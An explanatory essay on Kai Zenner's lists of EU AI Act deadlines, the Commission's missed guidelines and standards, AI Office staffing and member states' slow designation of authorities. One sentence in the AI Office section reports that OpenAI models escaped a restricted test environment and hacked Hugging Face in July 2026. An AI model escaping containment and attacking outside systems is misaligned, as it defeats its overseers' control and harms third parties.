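# Kai Zenner's tracking of the EU AI Act's secondary legislation, guidelines and deadlines

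## Kai Zenner and the AI Act's original timetable

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a handful of uses, allows others only under strict conditions, and has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as large language models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but almost all of its provisions were to start applying later, in stages over the next three years. In the meantime, the European Commission had to write guidelines and templates, and the member states had to name supervisory authorities and set fines. That summer Kai Zenner, an aide in the European Parliament, went through the text article by article and published lists of who had to do what, and by when.

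Zenner is head of office and digital policy adviser to Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP) in the centre-right European People's Party group. According to CAIML's *Kai Zenner*, a biography on the site of a Vienna research centre, he took the job in mid-2017 after working in the Brussels office of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation. Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache steered the AI Act through Parliament as its rapporteurs. APEL's *Axel Voss*, a speaker page from the Portuguese publishers' association, describes Voss as "(shadow-)rapporteur". A shadow rapporteur is an MEP who negotiates a bill for a political group. Tech Policy Press' *Kai Zenner* describes Zenner as involved in the negotiations "on a technical level", where staff work through the wording before the politicians meet. A profile by Table.Media, a German news publisher, credits him with informing the public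 about the Act like no one else, through social media and his blog, and reports his wish to make the process a bit more transparent.

So Zenner knew the text from the inside, which helps in compiling its deadlines but does not make him neutral. In his 2024 slides, *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness*, he credits the Act with sharing duties along the supply chain but complains of vague wording, unclear procedures and "governance chaos". These are his opinions and not necessarily those of Voss or Parliament. *Kai Zenner*, his page on the website of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, states that his views are personal and do not represent Parliament or the party group. Strictly, that statement covers only a memo he wrote there about a separate inventory of EU digital laws in general. But he also published the AI Act lists under his own name, so it seems fair to read them the same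 way.

He still held the post in September 2026. European Forum Alpbach's 2026 speaker page, *Kai Zenner*, gives the same title. So does Foundry's *Kai Zenner*, which announced his 16 September talk. There is no sign of a change since.

### Why a law in force needed more texts

In his slides, Zenner calls the AI Act a special type of product safety law. It follows the model the EU uses for toys and radio equipment. The law states in general terms what a product must achieve, and other documents turn that into something an engineer can check. Article 15, for instance, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust. It does not specify how to measure accuracy, but the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks. Many other articles leave a similar gap. Zenner calls the texts that fill these gaps "secondary legislation", using the term more loosely than a lawyer would,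 since he includes documents that are not binding law.

Delegated acts and implementing acts are the two binding instruments. With a delegated act, the Commission amends or supplements non-essential parts of the law itself, and Parliament or the Council of member-state governments can block it. For example, the Act presumes that a GPAI model has high-impact capabilities, and so counts as a model with systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Because hardware and algorithms improve, Article 51(3) lets the Commission change that threshold by delegated act, without reopening the whole law. An implementing act leaves the law as it is and sets uniform conditions for carrying it out, and a committee of member states checks it. Article 72(3), for example, provides for an implementing act that sets out a template for a provider's plan for monitoring a high-risk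 system after selling it.

The Commission uses guidelines to explain how it interprets the law. They are not binding, but companies and authorities will still want to know that interpretation. Under Article 6(5), the Commission must explain when a system in one of the sensitive areas of Annex III, such as recruitment, exceptionally does not count as high-risk, and give practical examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not.

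A code of practice is a set of voluntary commitments that the Commission helps industry, researchers and civil society to draw up. The main one, under Article 56, is for GPAI models. A provider that follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission can also adopt an implementing act that gives a code general validity across the EU, or that sets common rules if the code proves inadequate.

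That leaves harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, a company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity. If it builds its risk management to the relevant standard, authorities start by assuming that it meets the Act's risk-management requirement. Without a standard, the company must still meet the requirement but has to work out how on its own. Zenner saw a difficulty here early on. The Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and he points out in his slides that the product-safety system has little experience with rights, "in particular with regard to technical standards". If standards are missing, the Act allows the Commission to issue "common specifications" by implementing act.

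### The calendar in Article 113

In *The AI Act*, his list of the Commission's tasks, Zenner takes the calendar from Article 113. The Act generally applies 24 months after entry into force, but three groups of provisions have different dates.

| Application date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and AI literacy (Articles 1–4), prohibited practices (Article 5) |
| 2 August 2025 | GPAI models (Articles 51–56), governance (64–70), bodies that certify AI systems (28–39), confidentiality (78), penalties (99–100) |
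| 2 August 2026 | The rest, including high-risk systems under Annex III and the transparency duties of Article 50 |
| 2 August 2027 | Article 6(1) and Annex I: high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* still showed the same four dates in May 2026, shortly before the AI omnibus, an amending regulation, postponed the high-risk rules.

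The AI Act's prohibitions applied six months before its articles on penalties did. Providers of GPAI models had duties from 2 August 2025, but Zenner dates the Commission's powers to demand documents, examine a model and impose fines (up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher) to 2 August 2026.

The dates count from entry into force, which depended on publication in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. Before that day, any date was an estimate. In his slides, Zenner expected publication between May and August 2024 and put the start of the prohibitions at December 2024, two months too early. That is probably one reason why people in Brussels were quoting different dates.

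Article 111 adds rules for AI that was already in use. Zenner introduces it as covering systems on the market "before the AI Act entered into force", which is loose, because the cut-off dates he goes on to list fall one to three years after that. In his paraphrase there are three cases:

- AI components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems (Annex X), such as the Schengen Information System that police and border guards share, have until 31 December 2030 if they went into service before 2 August 2027.
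- Any other high-risk system that was on the market before 2 August 2026 comes under the Act only once its design changes significantly. Where the provider or deployer is a public authority, the system must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- GPAI models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027.

The second case matters most in practice. If a company had sold the same recruitment software to a private firm and a city hall in July 2026, the city hall's copy would have had to comply by August 2030 under the original dates. The private firm's copy could have stayed outside the high-risk rules indefinitely, as long as nobody redesigned it. Zenner's lists give only the dates for systems and models that reached the market after the cut-off.

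### Two kinds of date

The dates above are application dates, from which a provision binds those it addresses. The lists also contain delivery deadlines, by which the Commission or a member state must have produced something. For example, the Article 6(5) guidelines on what counts as high-risk had a delivery deadline of 2 February 2026, and the high-risk rules they explain were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A software firm unsure whether its product was high-risk would have had six months to read the guidelines and prepare. If the Commission delivered late, the firm would lose some of that time, because only a change in the law can move an application date.

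Most rows in the lists have no delivery deadline. For these, Zenner writes that there is "no concrete time frame" and gives the date from which the relevant article applies. The guidelines on simpler quality management for very small firms, for example, have 2 August 2026 beside them, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a due date. In at least one case, his table probably understates an obligation. It gives no time frame for regulatory sandboxes, supervised environments in which companies can test AI systems, but according to the European Commission's timeline, each country should have at least one in place by 2 August 2026.

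### The lists and their readers

Zenner said he made the lists because he kept hearing conflicting numbers and dates. Commission officials said on panels that they had to draft around 70 implementing and delegated acts, a figure that Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) repeated from him that July. People outside the institutions contradicted one another about templates and guidelines. In *The AI Act*, the web version of his member-state list, Zenner (2024) adds that no one seemed to know what role the AI Office (the part of the Commission that implements the Act), the member states and public authorities would play. So he spent two weeks reading the law and the Commission decision that set up the AI Office.

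Zenner concluded that the estimates he had heard were "not so far off", but his own count is well below the estimate of 70 acts. He counts 17 delegated and implementing acts, or 39 items of secondary legislation if all guidelines, templates and codes are included.

Zenner blames part of the confusion on the negotiations. He says the political agreement of December 2023 made the AI Office responsible only for GPAI models, but that the drafters later put its name into many other chapters, often in place of the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Act defines every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, so he argues that the member states gave up many of their powers, "probably without realizing". He offers no documents for this, but he was close enough to the drafting to make his account somewhat credible.

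Zenner wrote his two lists for civil society groups, academics and smaller companies without the staff to follow the Act's implementation themselves. One list has 130 tasks for the Commission, and the other has 88 for the member states. The member-state list first appeared in July 2024 as a 22-page document (Zenner, *The EU AI Act*). In both lists, each row names the article, usually with the recital that explains it, then describes the task and gives the date. The member-state list does not separate the tasks of a country's different authorities, so a ministry would still have had to divide up the work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, republished both lists on its AI Act website with light editing and invited readers to report mistakes.

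In August 2024 Zenner and Simone Mohrs condensed the Commission list into a four-page infographic, available on the Future of Life Institute's site, which sets the tasks against columns of dates. The institute's companion *Responsibilities of the Member States* (2024) does the same for national governments. The Commission infographic is quicker to use than the full list but less reliable. Both kinds of date share the same columns, with asterisks marking some of the delivery deadlines, and the shortening introduced at least one error. Under Article 93 the Commission can request that a GPAI provider reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The list has this right, but in the infographic the provider "can request measures". A line at the foot of the page disclaims responsibility for correctness, so it is safer to check a particular entry against the full list or, better, the Act.

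The latest dated versions in circulation are from October 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act* (2024) lists the Commission's tasks for 2024 and 2025 in date order, and a companion document from the Future of Life Institute (2024) does the same for the member states. It is unclear whether Zenner contributed to either. No later revision by Zenner himself has surfaced, though there may be one on his personal website, which the July document links to on every page. The lists in circulation therefore show the timetable as it stood in 2024, before any of the main deadlines.

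## The Commission's tasks and which deadlines it met

Zenner divides the Commission's 130 tasks into four tables. Table A has 39 tasks for setting up the governance system, such as selecting a scientific panel of independent experts and building an EU database of high-risk AI systems. Table B has 39 pieces of secondary legislation. Table C has 34 kinds of enforcement work, from registering incident reports to fining a GPAI provider. Table D has 18 tasks for evaluating the law, the last due in 2031.

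The tasks vary widely in size. Giving each certification body an identification number counts as one, and so does establishing the scientific panel. Some tasks also appear twice. The EU database has two rows in Table A, and two rows of Table C describe in identical words how the Commission assesses GPAI providers that follow neither a code of practice nor a standard. The total of 130 is therefore only a rough measure of the workload. The dates are also inconsistent, since Zenner's introduction gives 2 February 2025 as the start of some enforcement, but no row in Table C has a date before 2 August 2025. These problems matter little to someone looking up a particular article.

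### What Table B counts

Most of the texts that companies were waiting for are in Table B.

| Type of text | Items | Rows | Items with a fixed date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated acts | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Implementing acts | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Guidelines | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Templates and benchmarks | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Codes of practice | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Kinds of code of conduct | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Standardisation request | 1 | 1 | 0 |
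| Total | 39 | 34 | 4 |

There are five more items than rows because the row for Article 96 holds six sets of guidelines. They cover the requirements for high-risk systems, the prohibited practices, the meaning of "substantial modification", the transparency duties of Article 50, the Act's relationship to existing product laws, and the definition of an AI system. It makes sense to count them separately because the Commission has been publishing them separately, in some cases more than a year apart.

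Zenner called the officials' estimate of around 70 delegated and implementing acts "not so far off", which is harder to defend. His own list contains only 17 such acts, about a quarter of the estimate. Even all the items in Table B add up to little more than half of 70.

The remark makes more sense if the officials meant everything the Commission had to write or set up, because Tables A and B together list 78 tasks. CMS's *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*, a law firm's overview, gives a similar total of more than 80 "accompanying measures", which include guidelines and codes of conduct. The officials may instead have been counting documents while Zenner was counting legal powers. The Commission could use a single power several times, for example to issue common specifications for different requirements. Zenner doesn't say which he had in mind, but in either case his list doesn't support a figure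 of 70 binding acts.

The figure of 17 isn't exact either. Article 68 requires an implementing act to set up the scientific panel, and the Commission adopted one in March 2025, but Zenner lists setting up the panel only in Table A. He also marks 16 of the 17 acts "when deemed necessary". That label fits the delegated acts, which all depend on the Commission seeing a need for a change. But the Act says that the Commission "shall" adopt implementing acts on regulatory sandboxes, plans for real-world testing, and the procedures for evaluating and fining GPAI providers, so these are mandatory even though they have no deadline.

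The total has grown since. According to a law firm's client note, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission must now also adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027. These must specify which high-risk requirements can be limited where existing product law gives equivalent or better protection.

### The four fixed dates

Only four of the 39 items in Table B have a fixed delivery deadline. Across the whole list, 11 of 130 items have one, and the other seven are evaluations in Table D, most of them due in 2028 or later. For nearly everything else, Zenner gives the date from which the relevant article applies.

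The Commission missed all four. The table below adds the harmonised standards, which had deadlines of their own outside Zenner's list.

| Item | Delivery deadline | What happened | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI code of practice | 2 May 2025 | Published 10 July 2025 | In use |
| Guidance on reporting serious incidents | 2 August 2025 | Draft on 26 September 2025 | Unclear whether a final version exists |
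| Guidelines on high-risk classification | 2 February 2026 | Draft on 19 May 2026 | Final version promised by the end of 2026 |
| Template for post-market monitoring plans | 2 February 2026 | No sign of one by the deadline | Replaced by a voluntary template, due 2 September 2027 |
| Harmonised standards for high-risk systems | April 2025, then August 2025 | Both deadlines missed | One standard published, in October 2026 |

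The code of practice was ten weeks late. Providers of GPAI models had expected three months to study it before their duties began on 2 August 2025, but they got about three weeks. The delay probably did little damage, because the Commission could not fine them for another year. The delay in the incident guidance mattered even less at the time, because the reporting duty was not due to apply until August 2026.

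The late classification guidelines were a more serious problem. Companies were supposed to have six months between the guidelines and the start of the high-risk rules. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) describes a "long awaited" draft that came out less than eleven weeks before the original application date. By then the EU was already postponing the high-risk rules. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that the guidance and the new dates arrived in the same week. Companies avoided having to comply based on a draft only because the law was changing.

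Zenner's row for the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) mentions only the exceptions for Annex III systems and a list of examples, but the draft covers all of Article 6, including AI in regulated products. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the Commission's reading makes more of those products high-risk than businesses may have assumed, and that the Annex III exception could be narrower than many providers expect. If the final text keeps that reading, some companies that classified their own products before it was published will have to reclassify them.

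The Commission extended the consultation on the draft guidelines by a month, to 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) that the Commission promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, but there was no sign of them in early December.

The monitoring template was originally meant to be binding. In its proposal for the AI omnibus, the Commission asked to drop the harmonised plan, according to a Council of the EU document on the proposal. The European Parliament and the Council compromised in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026. The Commission must now give companies guidance with a voluntary template, due 19 months after the original deadline.

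### An undated item: the definition of an AI system

For items without a deadline, the date in Zenner's table can be misleading. The guidelines on the definition of an AI system are the clearest case. Zenner dates them 2 August 2026 because they fall under Article 96, which applies from that date. But the definition is in Article 3, which applied from 2 February 2025, along with the prohibitions. A company needs to know whether its software counts as an AI system before it can work out what the Act requires of it, so guidelines issued in August 2026 would have come a year and a half too late.

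The Commission published the guidelines on 6 February 2025, almost eighteen months before the date in the table but four days after companies first needed them. The four days probably did no harm, since fines for prohibited practices were still six months away, but nobody could have used the guidelines to prepare.

Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Commission's guidelines break this definition into seven elements. The most important is inference, because it separates AI from ordinary software. Machine learning qualifies, as do systems that reason from knowledge or rules encoded by experts. The guidelines exclude database sorting and filtering, chess programs built on classical heuristics,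 and tools that are too simple, such as one that forecasts a share price by always giving the historical average.

Lawyers found the definition's boundary hard to apply, particularly for statistical methods. The Commission excludes some systems that use linear or logistic regression because, it says, they only speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, though it concedes that they can infer. But logistic regression is a standard machine-learning technique, and banks have long used it for credit scoring, which is on the Act's high-risk list. A bank can't easily tell from the guidelines whether the Act covers such a scorecard, and the Commission declined to draw up an exhaustive list because it wants systems assessed case by case. No comment by Zenner on these guidelines has been found.

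The Commission published its guidelines on prohibited practices the same week, on 4 February 2025, and its *AI Act* page presents the two documents as a pair. Piñeiro (2026), in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia*, reports that the Commission published the transparency guidelines on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the transparency duties began. So at least three of the six Article 96 guidelines came out within two weeks before or after the provisions they explain began to apply. It looks as if the Commission was aiming for the application date when the law set no other deadline, which is not much use to a company that has to redesign a product.

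Guidance on the actual requirements for high-risk systems had not been published when Bollard and colleagues wrote in May 2026. The template for the fundamental rights impact assessment is also unfinished. Some organisations will have to assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's rights before using them. Zenner's table lists 2 August 2026 for the template. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission was consulting on a draft in November 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027. Under the original calendar, organisations would by then have been doing these assessments for more than three months without the template. The postponement gives them until 2 December 2027.

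### The standards

The longest delay, in the harmonised standards, is missing from Zenner's list. Table B has a row for the Commission's request for these standards, but that request, not the Act, set the deadlines for the standards themselves.

*AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, traces the delay in standards for high-risk AI. The Commission requested them from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, with a deadline of April 2025. In June 2025, after that deadline had passed, it updated the request and gave them until August. CEN and CENELEC missed the new deadline too, and the delay later became one of the official reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. In autumn 2025 the two bodies announced exceptional measures to speed up the work, as Uuk noted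 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, but the first standard took almost another year to appear.

That standard, published in October 2026, covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its own procedures. It should help a company show that it has someone responsible for testing and a process for fixing faults. According to Marcelin, the other standards were still under development that month. A company that wants to know how to measure the accuracy of its recruitment software, for example, still has no finished standard to follow.

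Standards for GPAI models are further behind. The Commission was to issue the standardisation request "without undue delay" after August 2024, and Zenner's row for it covers the obligations on GPAI providers "as applicable". Marcelin writes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for GPAI models. It instead points providers to the code of practice, which it calls a comparable tool, but a provider that follows the code does not get the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

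### The AI Office's capacity

In the introduction to his 2024 list, Zenner warned that the "slow buildup of the AI Office" and its bureaucratic procedures would make the deadlines very hard to meet. The Commission missed them, but his explanation fits only some of the delays. A larger office could probably have finished the guidelines sooner, since the Commission produces them itself. But the standards depend on CEN and CENELEC, and the binding monitoring template was dropped because the Commission no longer wanted it.

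In a June 2025 podcast interview, *Addressing Questions Over Europe's AI Act, Digital Sovereignty, and More* (Jahangir, 2025), Zenner said the Commission should stop blaming only late member states and companies, and admit that the AI Office did "not have enough capacities" to enforce even the GPAI rules. He evidently believed this, but he was suggesting what the Commission should say, not reporting inside information about staffing. He described the staff as highly qualified and often working day and night, and he thought a slow start was normal when so many new digital laws arrived at once.

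He thought hiring would not be enough because the Commission's departments were working in isolation. He gave the example of a deepfake, which can fall under the AI Act, the data protection regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. In 2024 he had already worried that naming the AI Office throughout the Act might shut other departments out. *European Way*, a paper he co-wrote, proposed moving enforcement from the Commission's departments to a more independent digital agency. He compared the agency to BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators. If there was no political support for that, he wanted at least a forum where the different enforcers could coordinate, as British regulators have.

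An analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface gives some independent support to the point about silos. She looked at how the DSA and the AI Act divide responsibility for ChatGPT. Like Zenner, she sees the main remaining gap as institutional, and she recommends that the DSA team and the AI Office connect their risk assessments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised her analysis in October 2026, sixteen months after Zenner's interview.

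The published staffing figures are roughly consistent but low. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the office's budget at €46.5 million, compared with the £100 million Britain's AI Security Institute started with, and found that at least two people had left the office for the institute within a year. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models, just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers over GPAI providers in August 2026. In Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the office has more than 140 staff, including more than 40 working on AI safety, most of them with technical backgrounds. A *New York Times* report of 27 September 2026 by Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang, summarised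 by Uuk in newsletter 112, also puts the safety unit at about 40 people and found that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement.

McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. That number doesn't fit the other staffing figures, because the safety unit should have had close to 80 people by late September if all 38 had joined it. Perhaps they had not started yet, or they work elsewhere in the office.

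Voss, not Zenner, criticised enforcement that autumn, telling a POLITICO podcast that it was "not on the level" he would like. The AI Office had at least begun enforcement. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to GPAI providers to 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce their obligations. By November, according to Uuk's newsletter 115, the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recorded, where these affected the EU, and what they had changed in response.

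Some obstacles would remain even with more staff. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, so it was unclear how far the Commission could act.

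## What member states had to do and how ready they were

The AI Office supervises GPAI models, but national authorities oversee most other AI systems, such as recruitment software. Zenner's second list has 88 tasks for the member states. Table A has 18 tasks for setting up authorities and procedures. Table B has seven on national laws and secondary legislation, several of them optional, such as giving workers stronger protection against their employers' AI. Table C has 55 kinds of enforcement work, from receiving incident reports to ordering a product off the market. Table D has eight reports and reviews.

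Only four of the 88 tasks have a fixed delivery deadline in the list.

| Task | Delivery deadline |
|---|---|
| Name the bodies that protect fundamental rights | 2 November 2024 |
| Publish the authorities' contact details | 2 August 2025 |
| Set penalties and notify the Commission of them | 2 August 2025 |
| Report to the Commission on the authorities' money and staff | 2 August 2025, then every two years |

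For five annual reports and reviews, Zenner works out the first date himself by adding a year to the application date.

The most important task was naming the authorities. The list gives "no concrete time frame" for this, only the application date of 2 August 2025, which in practice serves as the deadline. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, a web page with a register of national contact points, treats that date as the deadline and says that the Commission may open infringement procedures against states that miss it.

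The difference matters for regulatory sandboxes. Article 57(1) set 2 August 2026 as a real deadline, as Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) confirms, so the list's entry is wrong. A ministry relying on it could have started planning its sandbox on the day the sandbox was supposed to open. The AI omnibus later moved the deadline. Zenner makes a smaller error in Table C, where he dates the registration of police notifications about live facial recognition to August 2025. Table D correctly counts the same article from February 2025.

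### What a state needs before it can enforce anything

A state needs at least two authorities. One is the notifying authority, which approves and monitors the private or public bodies that certify AI systems. Some biometric systems need this outside certification, and so does AI in products that already require it, such as many medical devices. If a state has no notifying authority, its testing companies can't get approval to certify AI systems, and providers have to look for a certifier elsewhere in the EU.

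The market surveillance authority investigates suspected breaches. For example, once the high-risk rules apply, a job applicant who suspects that a company's recruitment software breaks them can complain to the authority, which can demand the provider's documentation and training data. It can ask for the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. If it finds a breach, it can order the provider to fix or withdraw the software. If the provider does nothing, the authority can ban the software from the national market and must inform the Commission and the other states, which have three months to object.

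A state with several market surveillance authorities must choose one as its single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other countries. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can request a provider's documentation and, if that isn't enough, ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test.

The state also has to pass rules on penalties. The AI Act sets the maximum fines, but national law has to settle who imposes them and how a company can appeal. According to Simmons & Simmons, Germany also added fines of up to €50,000 for breaches that the Act's fines don't cover, such as failing to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Finally, the authorities need enough money, equipment and qualified staff, and the state is supposed to review this every year.

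Zenner's Table C lists 55 kinds of enforcement work, 15 dated August 2025 and 40 dated August 2026. A state that named its authorities a few months late therefore missed less work than the full list suggests. The delay mattered most for prohibited practices, because fines for those were possible from 2 August 2025, but only in countries where an authority could impose them.

### The AI Board and the AI Office

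Zenner's complaint that "AI Office" replaced "AI Board" in many chapters is about the member states' influence at EU level. According to his list of the Commission's tasks, the negotiators at first worked with a system of two players, the Commission and the AI Board. The term "AI Office" came in only during the final negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission.

Each member state has one representative with a vote on the Board, while the Commission attends without a vote. The states have no seat in the AI Office. Each time the drafters replaced "Board" with "AI Office", they therefore moved a task out of the states' control.

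Zenner is probably right that the change would have weakened member states, but he may overstate how much. The Board mainly advises and coordinates, so the states would have lost influence over advice more than power to decide. They also still vote on implementing acts in committee and can block delegated acts through the Council. Zenner is only guessing that national negotiators didn't notice.

Two years later, the member states knowingly extended the AI Office's powers through the AI omnibus, which the Council, where the national governments sit, adopted on 29 June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the office now has sole responsibility for AI systems built on a GPAI model from the same corporate group and acts as market surveillance authority for AI in very large online platforms.

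### "Almost broke"

On 9 May 2025, less than three months before the deadline for naming authorities, Zenner told a conference at George Washington University that "most member states are almost broke" (Riley, 2025, *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise*, Bloomberg Law).

He pointed to data protection agencies, which some countries already struggled to fund and which were losing technical staff to companies that pay far more. An AI regulator would have the same problem, he argued, and without "real experts" it couldn't understand what companies were telling it. He also told Riley that a government in a budget crisis would rather pay for public services than for AI regulation, or might invest in AI companies in the hope of growth. Richer governments were investing in AI too, "and you don't want to enforce against that". He expected authorities to need at least two to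 three years to build up the capacity to regulate.

He named no country and gave no budget figures, at least in Riley's report. "Almost broke" is plainly an exaggeration if he meant it literally. The claim about motive is more interesting because it also applies to countries with plenty of money, but it is harder to test, since a government reluctant to enforce and one that is merely slow look much the same from outside.

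### How many states had named their authorities

In the same month as Zenner's remark, Clyde & Co's *Preparing for enforcement* (2025), a law firm's overview, found that some governments planned new authorities, while others wanted to give the work to existing ones, such as data protection agencies. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025), a study published that October with data up to 23 July, examined the governance structures of 14 member states. By June 2026, only seven of those 14 had designated both authorities they needed.

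Later counts measure different things. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) and the Future of Privacy Forum looked at the single points of contact in the Commission's register, while the Future of Life Institute reviewed national laws and plans country by country.

| Date | What was counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Contact points in the register | 8 of 27 | European Parliamentary Research Service |
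| April 2026 | The same, by status | 5 final, 3 awaiting a final national decision | European Commission |
| 17 June 2026 | States with both a notifying and a market surveillance authority | 9, with 12 part of the way and 6 with neither | Future of Life Institute |
| 17 June 2026 | States that had named their fundamental rights bodies | 27 of 27 | Future of Life Institute |
| After 24 July 2026 | Contact points in the register | The same 8 | Future of Privacy Forum |

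The register is a poor measure of readiness. Denmark's law took effect on time, on 2 August 2025, but Denmark's entry in the register was still blank the following April. Finland, Hungary and Malta were also missing, although the institute counted all three in June as having both authorities. Latvia, by contrast, has a contact point in the register but, according to the institute, only a government report recommending who should do the work. The institute's figure of nine is a better guide, and Germany's law, which came into force six weeks after the June count, raises it to at least ten.

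Even ten out of 27 is a bad result a year after the deadline, but it doesn't show that the states were short of money. Italy, which has one of the highest public debts in the EU, had both authorities by October 2025. Estonia and Bulgaria, which have some of the lowest, still hadn't named any authority in June 2026. Luxembourg, the richest member state per head, introduced its bill in December 2024 and hadn't passed it eighteen months later.

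Slow legislation fits the figures better. All 27 states named their fundamental rights bodies, some later than others, but this only required listing bodies that already existed. Giving an authority new powers usually takes a law. Of the 12 states that were partway there in June, at least eight had a draft law or a bill pending. The Netherlands had published its draft only in April 2026. Poland's lower house had passed a bill on 11 June, but it still had to go through the upper house.

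Disagreement over who should be in charge probably added to the delay in some countries, but the number of authorities involved doesn't explain much. Cyprus gave everything to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland spread market surveillance over 15 existing bodies, and both finished well before Germany.

None of this refutes Zenner's warning, which was about whether authorities could do the job once they existed. Naming an authority takes almost no effort. The reports on money and staff that states were due to send the Commission in August 2025 would be a much better test, although a state without an authority would have had little to report.

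### Germany

In 2024 Zenner used Germany as his example of a country that had chosen its authorities. It had "decided to appoint" its national accreditation body, the Deutsche Akkreditierungsstelle, as notifying authority and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecoms and energy, as market surveillance authority. A year later Germany missed the deadline. *Germany unprepared as EU AI Act enters enforcement phase* (Çelebi, 2025) reported on 6 August that consumer groups and regulators were urging the government to appoint an authority.

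Much of the delay was political. Germany's governing coalition collapsed in November 2024, and a new government took office only in May 2025. In January 2026 the Bundesnetzagentur was still preparing to be the single point of contact, a role it did not legally have. *Single point of contact*, a page on its website, said the agency would have the role unless the new government or parliament decided otherwise.

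The law then went through these steps:

- 11 September 2025: date of the ministry's draft, almost six weeks after the deadline.
- 10 February 2026: the cabinet adopts the bill, with changes to the authorities and the fines, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2026), a law firm's blog.
- 11 June 2026: the Bundestag passes it. In committee, the Bundestag reports, the governing parties voted for it, the AfD and the Greens voted against, and the Left abstained.
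- 10 July 2026: the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, gives its consent.
- 29 July 2026: the law enters into force, nearly a year late and four days before most of the AI Act began to apply.

Parliament took only about five months over the bill. Most of the time had gone before the cabinet agreed on a text.

Zenner's description turned out half right. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it was now market surveillance authority, single point of contact and central complaints office. Other regulators oversee AI in their own sectors, such as the financial supervisor BaFin in banking. But the accreditation body did not become the notifying authority. Under the government's bill, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundestag, 2026), which parliament left unchanged on this point, existing authorities approve certifiers for AI in regulated products.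 The Federal Office for Information Security approves certifiers for biometric systems for the time being, and the accreditation body only assesses and monitors them.

The bill also includes staffing and cost estimates, which Zenner's warning lacks. The government estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur would need 43 posts, about as many people as the AI Office has working on AI safety. It expected the public sector's costs to be about €49 million a year, with €15.9 million falling on the federal government and €33.1 million on the federal states and municipalities. Germany can afford the federal share, given a federal budget of more than €500 billion. But under the bill, ministries would have to cover that share from their own budgets, with the details left to later budget rounds. Zenner's doubt about whether governments will choose to pay is therefore still fair.

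Germany's 16 states, which bear two-thirds of the cost, also supervise the AI that their own schools, police and courts use. They can choose to hand this supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur. The industry association Bitkom warns in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* of a patchwork if the states don't coordinate. Simmons & Simmons point out that nobody has the power to settle disagreements between the authorities about what the AI Act means.

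There are gaps in the authorities' independence too. A special chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur, made up only of the agency's president and vice-presidents, handles sensitive uses such as policing and border control. The law guarantees the chamber "complete independence" but gives the agency no such guarantee in its ordinary work. If the agency suspects a federal tax authority of breaking the AI Act, it can act only with the finance ministry's agreement. If they can't agree in time, the case passes to the ministry.

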